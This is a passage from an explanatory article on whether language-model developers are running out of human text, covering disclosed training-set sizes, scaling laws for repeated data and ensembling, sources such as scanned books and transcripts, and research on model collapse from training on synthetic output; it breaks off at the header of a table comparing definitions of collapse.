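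| Model | Date | Training tokens | Share of a 300 trillion stock, if all were human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 10% |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 5% |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 8% |
| Trinity Large | early 2026 | 17 trillion | 6% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 trillion | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |
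| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | over 20 trillion | 7% |
| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | 22 trillion | 7% |

These counts suggest that the 2022 forecast was right about demand but underestimated supply. Training sets passed 10 trillion tokens on schedule. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table of openly downloadable models, lists DBRX at 12 trillion in March 2024, and Llama 3 followed in April with 15 trillion. If high-quality text had stopped at 10 trillion tokens, later developers would have needed worse text or synthetic data to go further. Microsoft instead collected three times that amount of human-written text. The forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026 was wrong because its definition of quality excluded most of the usable web.

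The 2024 forecast is still unresolved, but training sets are growing more slowly than it assumed. At 2.4-fold growth a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, a training set would reach about 150 trillion by December 2026. The largest developer-reported figure in the table, from April 2025, is 36 trillion, which is about a third of even the 100 trillion tokens of different text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI as estimating that training sets would match the stock in 2026, but 2026 was only the early end of Epoch's interval.

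The reason the disclosed totals stopped growing is less clear. Developers may have run short of text worth adding, or they may have found that choosing better text works better than adding more. A shortage would not necessarily explain the disappointing pretraining results of 2024. Developers can also still find new text when the totals are flat. For *GLM-5* (2026), a fresh crawl of code-hosting sites and a larger set of web pages containing code increased the number of unique code tokens by 28%.

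OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish token counts for their strongest models, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Some companies that release downloadable models disclose just as little. The European Open Source AI Index found no information about the pretraining data of Mistral Large 3. DeepSeek says in its model card only that its pretraining text is a mixture of public internet data and licensed data. A published total also may not show how many times each document was used in training or how much of the text was synthetic.

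Outsiders sometimes estimate the size of an undisclosed training set from training compute, and the results can be far off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token, so training on 33 trillion tokens took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone who knew only the operation count and applied the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have guessed 5.7 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the true figure.

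A mistake in the other direction may explain why Epoch AI's list gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would be half the effective stock. OpenAI has said only "trillions of tokens". The list gives the model's training compute as 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token. Dividing the compute by 6 × 5.1 billion gives 160 trillion, so the entry looks as if it was estimated this way. If so, it may count compute used for reinforcement learning as if it had been used to process training text.

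Even accurate counts of training text can be hard to compare because they use different units. *Motif 3* reports 12.5 trillion tokens using its own tokenizer, which can merge several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers in its comparison. Epoch AI's list gives 9 trillion for DBRX, while the model's developer reported 12 trillion tokens. The lower figure probably counts words.

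### Reading the same text again

Repeating text can stretch a limited supply, but the shortage argument assumes that each text is useful for training only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) by training about 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on limited sets of text repeated up to 1,500 times. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

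They summed up their results in a formula for the effective amount of data:

*D′* = *U* + *U* × *R\** × (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R\**))

- *D′* is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text.
- *U* is the number of different tokens.
- *R* is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of passes.
- *R\** is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Their estimate was about 15.

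*D′* then replaces *D* in Chinchilla's loss formula. For four passes over one trillion tokens, *R* is 3 and *e*^(−3/15) is 0.819. The repetitions count as 15 × (1 − 0.819), or 2.72, trillion fresh tokens, which brings the total to 3.72 trillion.

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the different tokens | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
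| 4 | 3.72 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.59 | 65% |
| 16 | 10.48 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.89 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16.00 | 0% |

This is why Epoch AI could multiply its estimate of the stock by up to 5, and the 300 trillion figure already includes that increase. Four passes over the 100 trillion tokens of distinct text would be equivalent to training on 372 trillion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found that computer code could also partly substitute for new text. Adding Python programs to the training set could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests of only natural language.

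But the formula underestimates the harm from heavy repetition. In the formula, the value of another pass can fall to zero but not below it, whereas real models can overfit, meaning that they memorize the training text and get worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including one with 44 passes. The loss started to rise partway through, and the formula's prediction of the final loss was much too low.

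Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, their law is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*Nᵅ* + *B*/(*U*(1 + *R*))ᵝ + *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

The third term counts repeated text as if it were fresh, and the last term adds a penalty for the repetition. *P* is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to its text, because a larger model can memorize more. In the most detailed version of the law, each extra repetition does more damage than the one before.

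Lovelace and colleagues tested their law against Muennighoff's formula by training the model that each one recommended. For 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the trained model had a perplexity of 19.34. Lovelace's gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, for a perplexity of 17.73 (lower is better). With half as much compute, the model based on Muennighoff's formula had scored 18.65, better than with the full amount. So a developer who puts all extra compute into more passes can end up with a worse model. The configurations that Lovelace's law recommended used three to five passes, which is consistent with the rule of thumb of about four.

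### Unlimited compute and a fixed amount of text

If compute keeps growing while text doesn't, developers will care less about what a model costs to train and more about how much it learns from each token. Kim and colleagues studied an extreme case, with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. The usual approach of making more passes over the data and using larger models stopped reducing the loss at about 3.75. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

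Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which makes memorizing harder by pulling the model's weights toward zero during training. The largest models needed about 30 times the standard amount. With this change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve approached 3.43. Their second remedy was to train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model learns somewhat different patterns. The fitted curves approached a loss of 3.17 as the number and size of the models grew without limit. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that loss.

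The figure of 5.17 comes from extrapolating several curves, because nobody can train an infinite ensemble. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. They also trained a single small model, with 300 million parameters, on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. In a separate test, they continued pretraining an existing model on mathematical text, and an ensemble that used 4 billion tokens did better than an ordinary run on 73 billion.

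Baron and colleagues extended this work by fitting rules for how weight decay and the number of ensemble members should change as compute grows. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations, and more compute made it worse. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and fell below 3.20 with ten times as much. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) adds the price of text. Its formula gives the same answer as Chinchilla when data are free and favors more passes over a smaller corpus as data become expensive.

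All of this evidence comes from small experiments. Kim and colleagues pretrained models on up to 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 20,000 times as many. The curves Kim and colleagues fitted predict that the advantage will stay about the same at larger sizes, but they call the analysis preliminary. Ensembles also multiply the compute needed to run a model unless developers compress them afterward.

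Even if the gains hold at full scale, each multiplies the effective supply of text only once, while demand on the old trend multiplies every year. Training on the same text four times is worth a factor of 3.7, which covers 18 months if demand grows 2.4-fold a year. Kim and colleagues measured their factor of 5.17 against an approach that already repeats its text, so it could add almost two more years. These methods can put off a shortage for much longer if training sets keep growing as slowly as the disclosed counts suggest.

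If text ran short, the loss could still fall for a while. Epoch AI calculates that developers could hold the text at 300 trillion tokens and keep enlarging the model, with gains equal to as much as a hundredfold increase in well-balanced training compute before the loss leveled off. With the original Chinchilla constants, the data penalty was 0.163 for Chinchilla itself, and it is 0.067 at 33 trillion tokens and 0.036 at 300 trillion. By this formula, developers have already removed more of the penalty than the rest of the stock could.

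### New human text

Books are the obvious source of more text. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many of them secondhand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper, according to court documents in a lawsuit brought by authors. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that this scanning was lawful and that training on the books was fair use. His ruling did not excuse Anthropic's separate library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

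A book of 100,000 words holds about 133,000 tokens, so a million books add 0.13 trillion. Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million different books existed. Scanning all of them would yield about 17 trillion tokens, half of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. Cost is less of an obstacle than the limited supply of books. If buying and scanning a used book costs $10, a trillion tokens cost $75 million, which is small compared with a $500 million training run. At the settlement's price of $3,000 a book, the same tokens would cost $22.5 billion.

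Developers can also recover text from documents they already have. For Qwen3, Alibaba extracted text from large numbers of PDF-like files using a model that reads images. People wrote this text, but earlier crawlers had skipped the files or handled them badly.

Transcribing speech yields less text than one might expect. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk makes about 12,000 tokens, so a million hours make 12 billion, less than a thousandth of a current training set. The web as a whole has much more video, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate at 1,350 trillion tokens, counting 30 tokens per second. That implies about 12.5 billion hours, which would yield 150 trillion tokens of transcripts if they were all continuous speech. Much of that video is music, silence or repetition,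 so the real figure must be well below this. A model that trains on the pictures and sound directly could get more from them, but Villalobos and colleagues did not think that video and images would be enough to prevent a shortage.

Private writing is the largest unused source of human text. "Will we run out of data?" estimates that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Adding both to the high estimate for the searchable web would give 3 quadrillion tokens and delay a shortage by about a year and a half. According to the paper, developers probably won't get most of this private text, because using it would violate people's privacy and several competing companies control it.

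Developers cannot fill a pretraining set by paying people to write new text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Typing at that pace would leave them no time to think about what to say. If experts were instead paid $60 an hour to write 1,000 careful words an hour, a trillion tokens (about 750 billion words) would take 750 million hours and cost $45 billion. Developers do hire doctors, lawyers and programmers through firms such as Surge AI and Mercor, but mostly for post-training, where a few thousand well-chosen examples or grading guides can change how a model behaves.

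## Why does a model trained on its own output get worse?

Machine-written text costs far less than text written by paid experts, but according to the collapse argument, each model's gaps carry over to the next model trained on its output. Shumailov and colleagues named this effect in a 2023 preprint and published their results in Nature in July 2024. They trace the effect to three kinds of error.

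### Three sources of error

The main source of error is finite sampling. A phrase that appears on average once in a billion tokens will probably be missing from a sample of a million. This error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

A model may also be too simple to represent the true pattern. Suppose the data cluster around 0 and 10, but the model can only be a single bell curve. The best fit centers on 5, a value that hardly ever occurred, and the next generation's training data will contain many values near 5. On its own, this error does no further damage after the first generation, because one bell curve can perfectly fit data generated by another.

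Imperfect training causes the errors that would remain even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. For example, the learning procedure may favor some solutions for reasons unrelated to the data. The three errors also interact, since a more flexible model can either smooth out sampling noise or memorize it and pass it on.

### Rare words disappear first

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses rare content, which may hardly affect its average performance. In late collapse, its output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data.

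Both stages appear in a simple language model that only counts words. The model records how often each word occurs in a text of *n* words, then generates a new text by drawing *n* words at random with those frequencies. The new text replaces the old one, and the process repeats. A word that occurs once in a text has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the next one, and after that it can never come back.

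*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives a formula for how fast rare words disappear. If a fairly rare word occurs λ times in the original text, its chance of surviving *k* rounds of training is about 1 − exp(−λ*gₖ*), where *g₁* = 1 and *gₖ₊₁* = 1 − exp(−*gₖ*).

| Occurrences in the original text | Chance of surviving 10 rounds | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
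|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 86% |

Shumailov and colleagues proved that the process is certain to end with only one word if each generation copies the observed frequencies exactly, draws a finite sample and uses only the previous generation's data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this outcome "total collapse". Each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original text.

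### The Gaussian case, with numbers

The standard mathematical example uses numbers instead of words. The model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose only parameters are its mean and its variance (a measure of spread).

1. Fit the mean and variance to *n* numbers.
2. Draw *n* new numbers from the fitted curve.
3. Discard the old numbers and fit the curve again.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so on average this estimate is only (1 − 1/*n*) times the true variance. After *k* rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)*ᵏ* times the original.

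With *n* = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round. The table also gives approximate medians, which are lower because a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average.

| Rounds | Expected variance, maximum likelihood | Median variance, maximum likelihood | Median variance, unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
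| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.00004 | 0.006 |

The last column shows that correcting the estimate doesn't help much. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1, but the variance in almost every run still goes to zero because the random errors multiply. If one round raises the variance by 10% and the next lowers it by 10%, it ends at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times its original value. Over many rounds these losses compound in nearly every run, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average at 1.

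The mean drifts too, because each generation centers its curve on the mean of a random sample. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the average squared drift approaches the original variance, so the process ends in a narrow spike, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

Shumailov and colleagues proved a version of this result for data with several dimensions. Their theorem assumes unbiased estimates, a fixed sample size and training only on the newest data. The original data can have any distribution with nonzero variance. Under these assumptions, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

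But the theorem doesn't specify how quickly collapse happens. Suresh and colleagues showed that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to *n*. With a million samples per round, the expected maximum-likelihood variance takes about 693,000 rounds to halve. A growing sample can prevent collapse altogether, as Ott also found in *Context Collapse* (2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every round, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original.

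Finite sampling is therefore a poor explanation of why a large model loses most of its variety within ten generations. It can still explain the loss of rare facts, because a fact that appears only twice in a corpus can be lost however large the corpus is.

### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect in language models using OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. Then they cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial data set as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They repeated this for nine generations and ran each experiment five times.

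When none of the original data was kept, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62, which is an increase of about 0.46 to 0.60 in log-perplexity. The later models still predicted Wikipedia much better than the untuned model had.

In the second setting, each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. These models made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the comparison isn't exact, but a small amount of human text prevented most of the decline.

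In the experiment's best-known example, the models were given a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first model wrote a muddled but relevant paragraph about church architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The researchers suspected that this kind of repetition was causing the collapse, so they penalized repeated phrases, but this made the models worse, doubling their perplexity.

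Later generations produced more text that the original model would have given a high probability, as the theory predicts, so the data lost variety. The data also gained errors, because later generations produced some text that the original model would almost never have produced.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to large developers. First, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model rather than pretraining one from scratch, partly because of the energy pretraining would have used. Second, they generated text with beam search, which compares several possible continuations and outputs one with a high probability. Beam search discards unlikely wording by design, so it probably caused some of the lost variety.

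### Image models and the cost of picking the best

The effect of choosing likely outputs is easier to see with images. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues trained successive image models from scratch in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024, first posted in July 2023). MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, after mad cow disease. One series used StyleGAN2, an image generator, with 70,000 photographs of faces as the original data. Another used a diffusion model with handwritten digits.

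In experiments with image generators, quality (how realistic the images were) and diversity (how much of the real variety they covered) both declined when each model trained only on ordinary samples from its predecessors. Faint cross-hatching in the first generated faces became stronger with each generation, and generated digits were illegible by the tenth.

Developers usually adjust a generator to produce more typical and better-looking images, or pick the best by hand, rather than use ordinary samples. In an experiment with images of digits, this kept the digits readable, but diversity fell faster, until the model was producing nearly the same ten images over and over.

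In the Gaussian example, suppose each generation draws its samples from a curve with only 70% of the fitted variance. After ten rounds, the expected variance is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3% of the original, even with a billion samples per round. A larger sample reduces random error but can't restore variety that the developer deliberately removed. Alemohammad and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with any amount of such narrowing, or none, if the sample size is fixed and each generation trains only on the previous one's output.

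When they kept the original photographs in every training set, the decline slowed but did not stop, although *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which adding to the original data kept the error bounded. When they gave each generation enough new real images, quality and diversity stopped falling and settled at a level that didn't depend on how good the first model was. A modest amount of synthetic data even helped, because it carried information from real images that earlier models were trained on. In simulations with narrowed sampling, too much synthetic data canceled this benefit, and the useful ratio of synthetic to real data shrank as the amount of real data grew.

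### Collapse as a changed scaling law

A developer usually wants to know what happens if a model trains on more synthetic data, rather than what happens after a hundred generations. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, derived an answer that needs only one generation. Their simplest theorem makes three assumptions:

- The data consist of separate items, and the item of rank *i* appears with a probability proportional to *i*^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law.
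- Each item has one correct answer. The model remembers every answer it has seen and fails on everything else.
- The synthetic data contain only the *k* most common items, with correct answers.

The error on real data then follows

error ≈ *T*^(−(1−1/β)) + *k*^(−(β−1))

where *T* is the number of training examples. The first term is the ordinary scaling law, which falls as training data grow. The second is the share of real cases that the synthetic data never cover, and more synthetic data can't reduce it.

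The theorem gives the error only up to constant factors. The table sets these factors to 1, so it shows the shape of the curve but not its true height. The table uses β = 1.5 and *k* = 1,000.

| Training examples | All real | All synthetic | 2% real, 98% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| 1 million | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.004 |

The error keeps falling in the second column but approaches a floor of 0.032 in the third. In the last column, the small share of real data seems to make no difference until the dataset is large, because it contains too few of the missing items. Past roughly *k*^β divided by the real share, here about 1.6 million examples, the error falls again as though only the real examples counted. Someone who stopped the experiment at a million examples would wrongly conclude that scaling had stopped reducing the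 error.

The cutoff *k* can come from settings that exclude unlikely tokens, or from the limited training data of the model that wrote the text. If that model trained on *T₀* examples, the second term becomes *T₀*^(−(1−1/β)), which is small when that model had far more data than the model learning from it. After *n* generations in a row, the term is *n* times as large, so the damage grows steadily.

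To check the theory on a larger model, Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. They gave the model the first 96 tokens of each passage and had it write the last 32. The first generation of synthetic data was useful for training, but the second was much less useful. Mixing in 2% of the original data greatly reduced the collapse. In another test, a small model learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, picking up new divisors in bursts. A second model, trained on the first one's output, never learned some of these divisors because the data it needed was missing.

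### Strong model collapse

The recovery with 2% real data depends on the second assumption, that each item has one correct answer and the synthetic data omit some items without contradicting the real data. When several continuations are possible, as in most writing, synthetic text can also misrepresent their probabilities. A model trained on a mixture then learns a compromise between the real and synthetic probabilities, and more of the same mixture won't correct the error.

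Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analyzed this problem using linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In the simplest case, the error on real data is approximately

error ≈ σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

- *n* is the number of training examples, and *d* is the number of inputs.
- σ² is the random noise in the answers.
- *p* is the synthetic share of the data.
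- *c*² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic answers differs from the real one.

This formula assumes that the inputs are independent, follow the same bell curve in both sources, and are few compared with the number of examples. It also assumes that *p* and *c*² stay fixed as the data grow, so only the first term goes to zero. The table uses σ² = *c*² = 1 and *d* = 100.

| Examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
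|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

This is the source of the claim that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. The claim is correct within the model, in the sense that the error stops falling once it reaches a floor. But the floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so at 1% it is a ten-thousandth of the floor for purely synthetic data. Developers would notice it only after they had reduced all other errors to that level. "Collapse" also has a different meaning here, because the model doesn't get worse from one generation to the next. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a count of at least eight definitions in the literature.

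The theorem counts any data that follow a different rule from the test data as synthetic, which could include human writing of another kind. The linear model can't distinguish the two sources, whereas a language model can often use the style of a passage to predict what comes next. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the error floor in the linear model. As real data become plentiful, the best weight for the synthetic examples approaches zero.

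The experiments give stronger evidence that synthetic data slows improvement than that it eventually stops it. In small networks that recognize handwritten digits, the gains from more data slowed and then flattened as the synthetic share rose. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on children's stories, mixed with stories from an earlier copy of the model. A moderate synthetic share delayed improvement, and they predicted a later plateau without observing one. The "real" stories in this test also came from a language model, Mixtral.

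Larger models did not reliably resist the effect. Deeper versions of GPT-2 trained only on synthetic stories had a lower loss than shallower ones below about 10 billion training tokens, but a higher loss above about 30 billion. The theory predicts this reversal because extra capacity helps a model cope with flawed examples when data is scarce relative to its size, but can let it copy the flaws more exactly when data is ample.

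Two papers from 2026 make the conditions for collapse more precise. *Preventing Model Collapse* concludes from a geometric analysis that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier results implied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* notes that the result of training on model output depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains, and how the sample size changes.

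### Collapse as cultural evolution

The statistical theories explain why rare content disappears, but they explain little about what replaces it. Guo and colleagues looked for an answer in research on how human languages change. In iterated learning experiments, one person learns an invented language and produces examples for the next person, who does the same. Over many steps, the language becomes more regular and easier to learn. A mathematical result about idealized learners suggests that this happens because the influence of the starting data fades, leaving a language that reflects what the learners were inclined to expect before they saw any examples.

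Guo and colleagues tested whether language models behave similarly. They ran Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, through ten generations of 50,000 passages. At every generation they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, so any damage could carry over only through the text, not the weights.

Rare sentence patterns lost the most diversity. In the Llama 2 runs, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%. By the third generation, regular forms like "wringed" had replaced uncommon irregular ones like "wrung", while "went" mostly survived all ten. A model that only counts words could lose "wrung" through finite sampling,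 but it could never produce "wringed". That form comes from the language model's tendency to follow regular patterns, which is closer to imperfect training than to finite sampling.

Guo and colleagues scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Llama 2's score improved from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31. They argue that a purely statistical theory predicts only decline, whereas the theory of cultural evolution predicts that a language first becomes more orderly and then too simple to express much.

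The early rise could also mean that the first generations merely cleaned up messy text. To test this, the researchers started again from artificial text that was already completely regular. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before it fell to 0.33. Tidying up may account for much of the original rise. The later fall was large in both cases. Training the next generation on only the 70% of passages that scored best on reading and summarizing tasks largely prevented it, but discarding 30% at random did not.

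## Does model collapse happen when human data are kept?

In the most alarming collapse experiments, each new dataset replaces the one before it. Developers, by contrast, keep the text they have, and most old web pages stay online. When researchers repeated the experiments but kept the original data, the loss usually stopped rising from one model generation to the next. It could still level off higher than it would have with real data alone, and rare content still tended to fade.

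### Replace and accumulate

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to train successive models. Under "replace", each model trains only on the output of the model before it. Under "accumulate", it trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

They pretrained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. After each round, the newest model generated another set of the same size. The table gives the loss on held-out stories.

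| Model | First model | Fourth model, replace | Fourth model, accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

When each round's generated text replaced the earlier training data, the GPT-2 model's loss reached 2.91 by the tenth round. It reached 9.85 when the models generated text at a lower temperature, which favors the most likely words. Even at that temperature, adding the new text to the earlier data kept the loss at 1.75 in the fourth round.

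The falling losses in the last column might suggest that the synthetic stories taught the models something. But the fourth model also trains for longer, since it makes one pass over four times as much text. A side experiment with a fifth of the stories allows a rough check. One pass over the original stories gave a loss of 2.56, and the fourth accumulate model improved this to 2.28. Three passes over the original stories alone gave 1.99. Rereading the original text worked better than adding synthetic text to it. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this test came from a machine.)

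Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Over eight rounds, its loss rose when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data and stayed roughly flat when the new data were added to it. In a model that generates human faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline in quality. Details such as glasses stopped appearing in the generated faces, although the model could still reproduce glasses from a photograph of someone wearing them.

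### Where π²/6 comes from

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with linear regression, extending a calculation by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. As in the formula for strong model collapse, *d* is the number of inputs and σ² is the random noise in the answers. Each generation adds *T* examples. A model fitted to *T* real examples misses the true rule by a random error whose average square is

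*v* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

With 100 inputs, 10,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, *v* is about 0.01.

When each generation's synthetic data replace the previous data, each model keeps the errors of the models before it and adds a new one. These errors are independent, so their average squares add up. If each new error has an average square of *v*, the total after *n* generations is *v* × *n*.

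Under accumulate, the calculation goes like this:

1. The *n*th model trains on *n* equal batches, so its fit is the average of the fits to the separate batches.
2. The first *n* − 1 batches together give back the previous model.
3. The previous model wrote the newest batch, so that batch gives the previous model plus a fresh error.
4. The average of all *n* batches is therefore the previous model plus 1/*n* of a fresh error.

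Squaring that error means that generation *n* adds only *v*/*n²*, and the total is

*v* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n²*)

This sum stays below 2 however many terms it has. The first term is 1, and each later term 1/*i²* is smaller than 1/(*i* − 1) − 1/*i*. Those differences add up to less than 1. Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century that the sum's exact limit is π²/6, or about 1.645.

The table gives the error as a multiple of *v*.

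| Generations | Replace | Replace, with growing datasets | Accumulate | Same amount of data, all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.60 | 1.60 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

In the third column, each dataset is as large as under "accumulate" but comes entirely from the newest model. The error grows slowly, roughly logarithmically, but without limit. So bounding the error requires keeping the old data, not just using a bigger dataset.

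By the hundredth generation, the original examples make up 1% of the accumulated data, yet the model's error is only 63% higher than the first model's. This is a strong result against runaway collapse, but it is much less encouraging for a developer who hoped to replace fresh text with a model's raw output, because performance in this setting plateaus. The hundredth model has trained on a hundred times as much data as the first without improving on it, whereas a hundred times as much real data would have cut the error by 99%.

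### A fixed training budget

The accumulate scenario assumes that each model trains on all the data so far, so each training run has to be larger than the last. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) added a middle case, in which the pool of data keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size.

They first repeated three kinds of test from Shumailov and colleagues: repeatedly fitting a bell curve, kernel density estimation (which turns scattered points into a smooth distribution), and fine-tuning a language model. In all three, replace led to collapse and accumulate did not. The language models were Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, much larger than those in the TinyStories tests. Their original fine-tuning data were about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers.

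For the bell curve, Kazdan and colleagues proved where the average variance ends up under accumulate. With *n* numbers per round, it approaches the original variance times

sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

For *n* = 100 this is 98.4%. Under replace, the median after 100 rounds was only about 36%.

The fixed-budget method fell between the other two in all five settings tested, including pretraining on TinyStories. Its loss rose faster than under accumulate and usually leveled off at a higher value. In these tests, capping training compute therefore made the damage worse but did not bring back runaway collapse. Nobody had proved a general theorem for this case when Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Position*.

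Kazdan and colleagues also asked whether the number of real examples matters more than their share of the data. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on mixtures of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to 40,000 synthetic ones. Both the number and the share affected the loss. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic data lowered the loss, and the best number of synthetic examples was also around 1,024. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised the loss. Some purely real datasets beat mixtures that contained ten times as many real examples.

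The smoothing test suggests why a little synthetic data can help. When real points are sparse, generated points fill the gaps between them. Once real points are plentiful, few gaps remain, and the generated points mostly add the model's mistakes. The threshold of 1,024 comes from one fine-tuning task and is weak evidence about pretraining on trillions of tokens. Kazdan and colleagues also barely filtered the synthetic answers for quality, removing only those longer than 512 tokens.

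### Eight definitions of collapse

Some researchers say that keeping real data prevents collapse, while under the theory of strong model collapse, 1% synthetic data can cause it. Part of this dispute is over what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, sometimes several in the same paper. They then applied all eight to the linear regression results above.

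| Definition of collapse | Does it happen under replace? | Under accumulate? |
|---|---|---|
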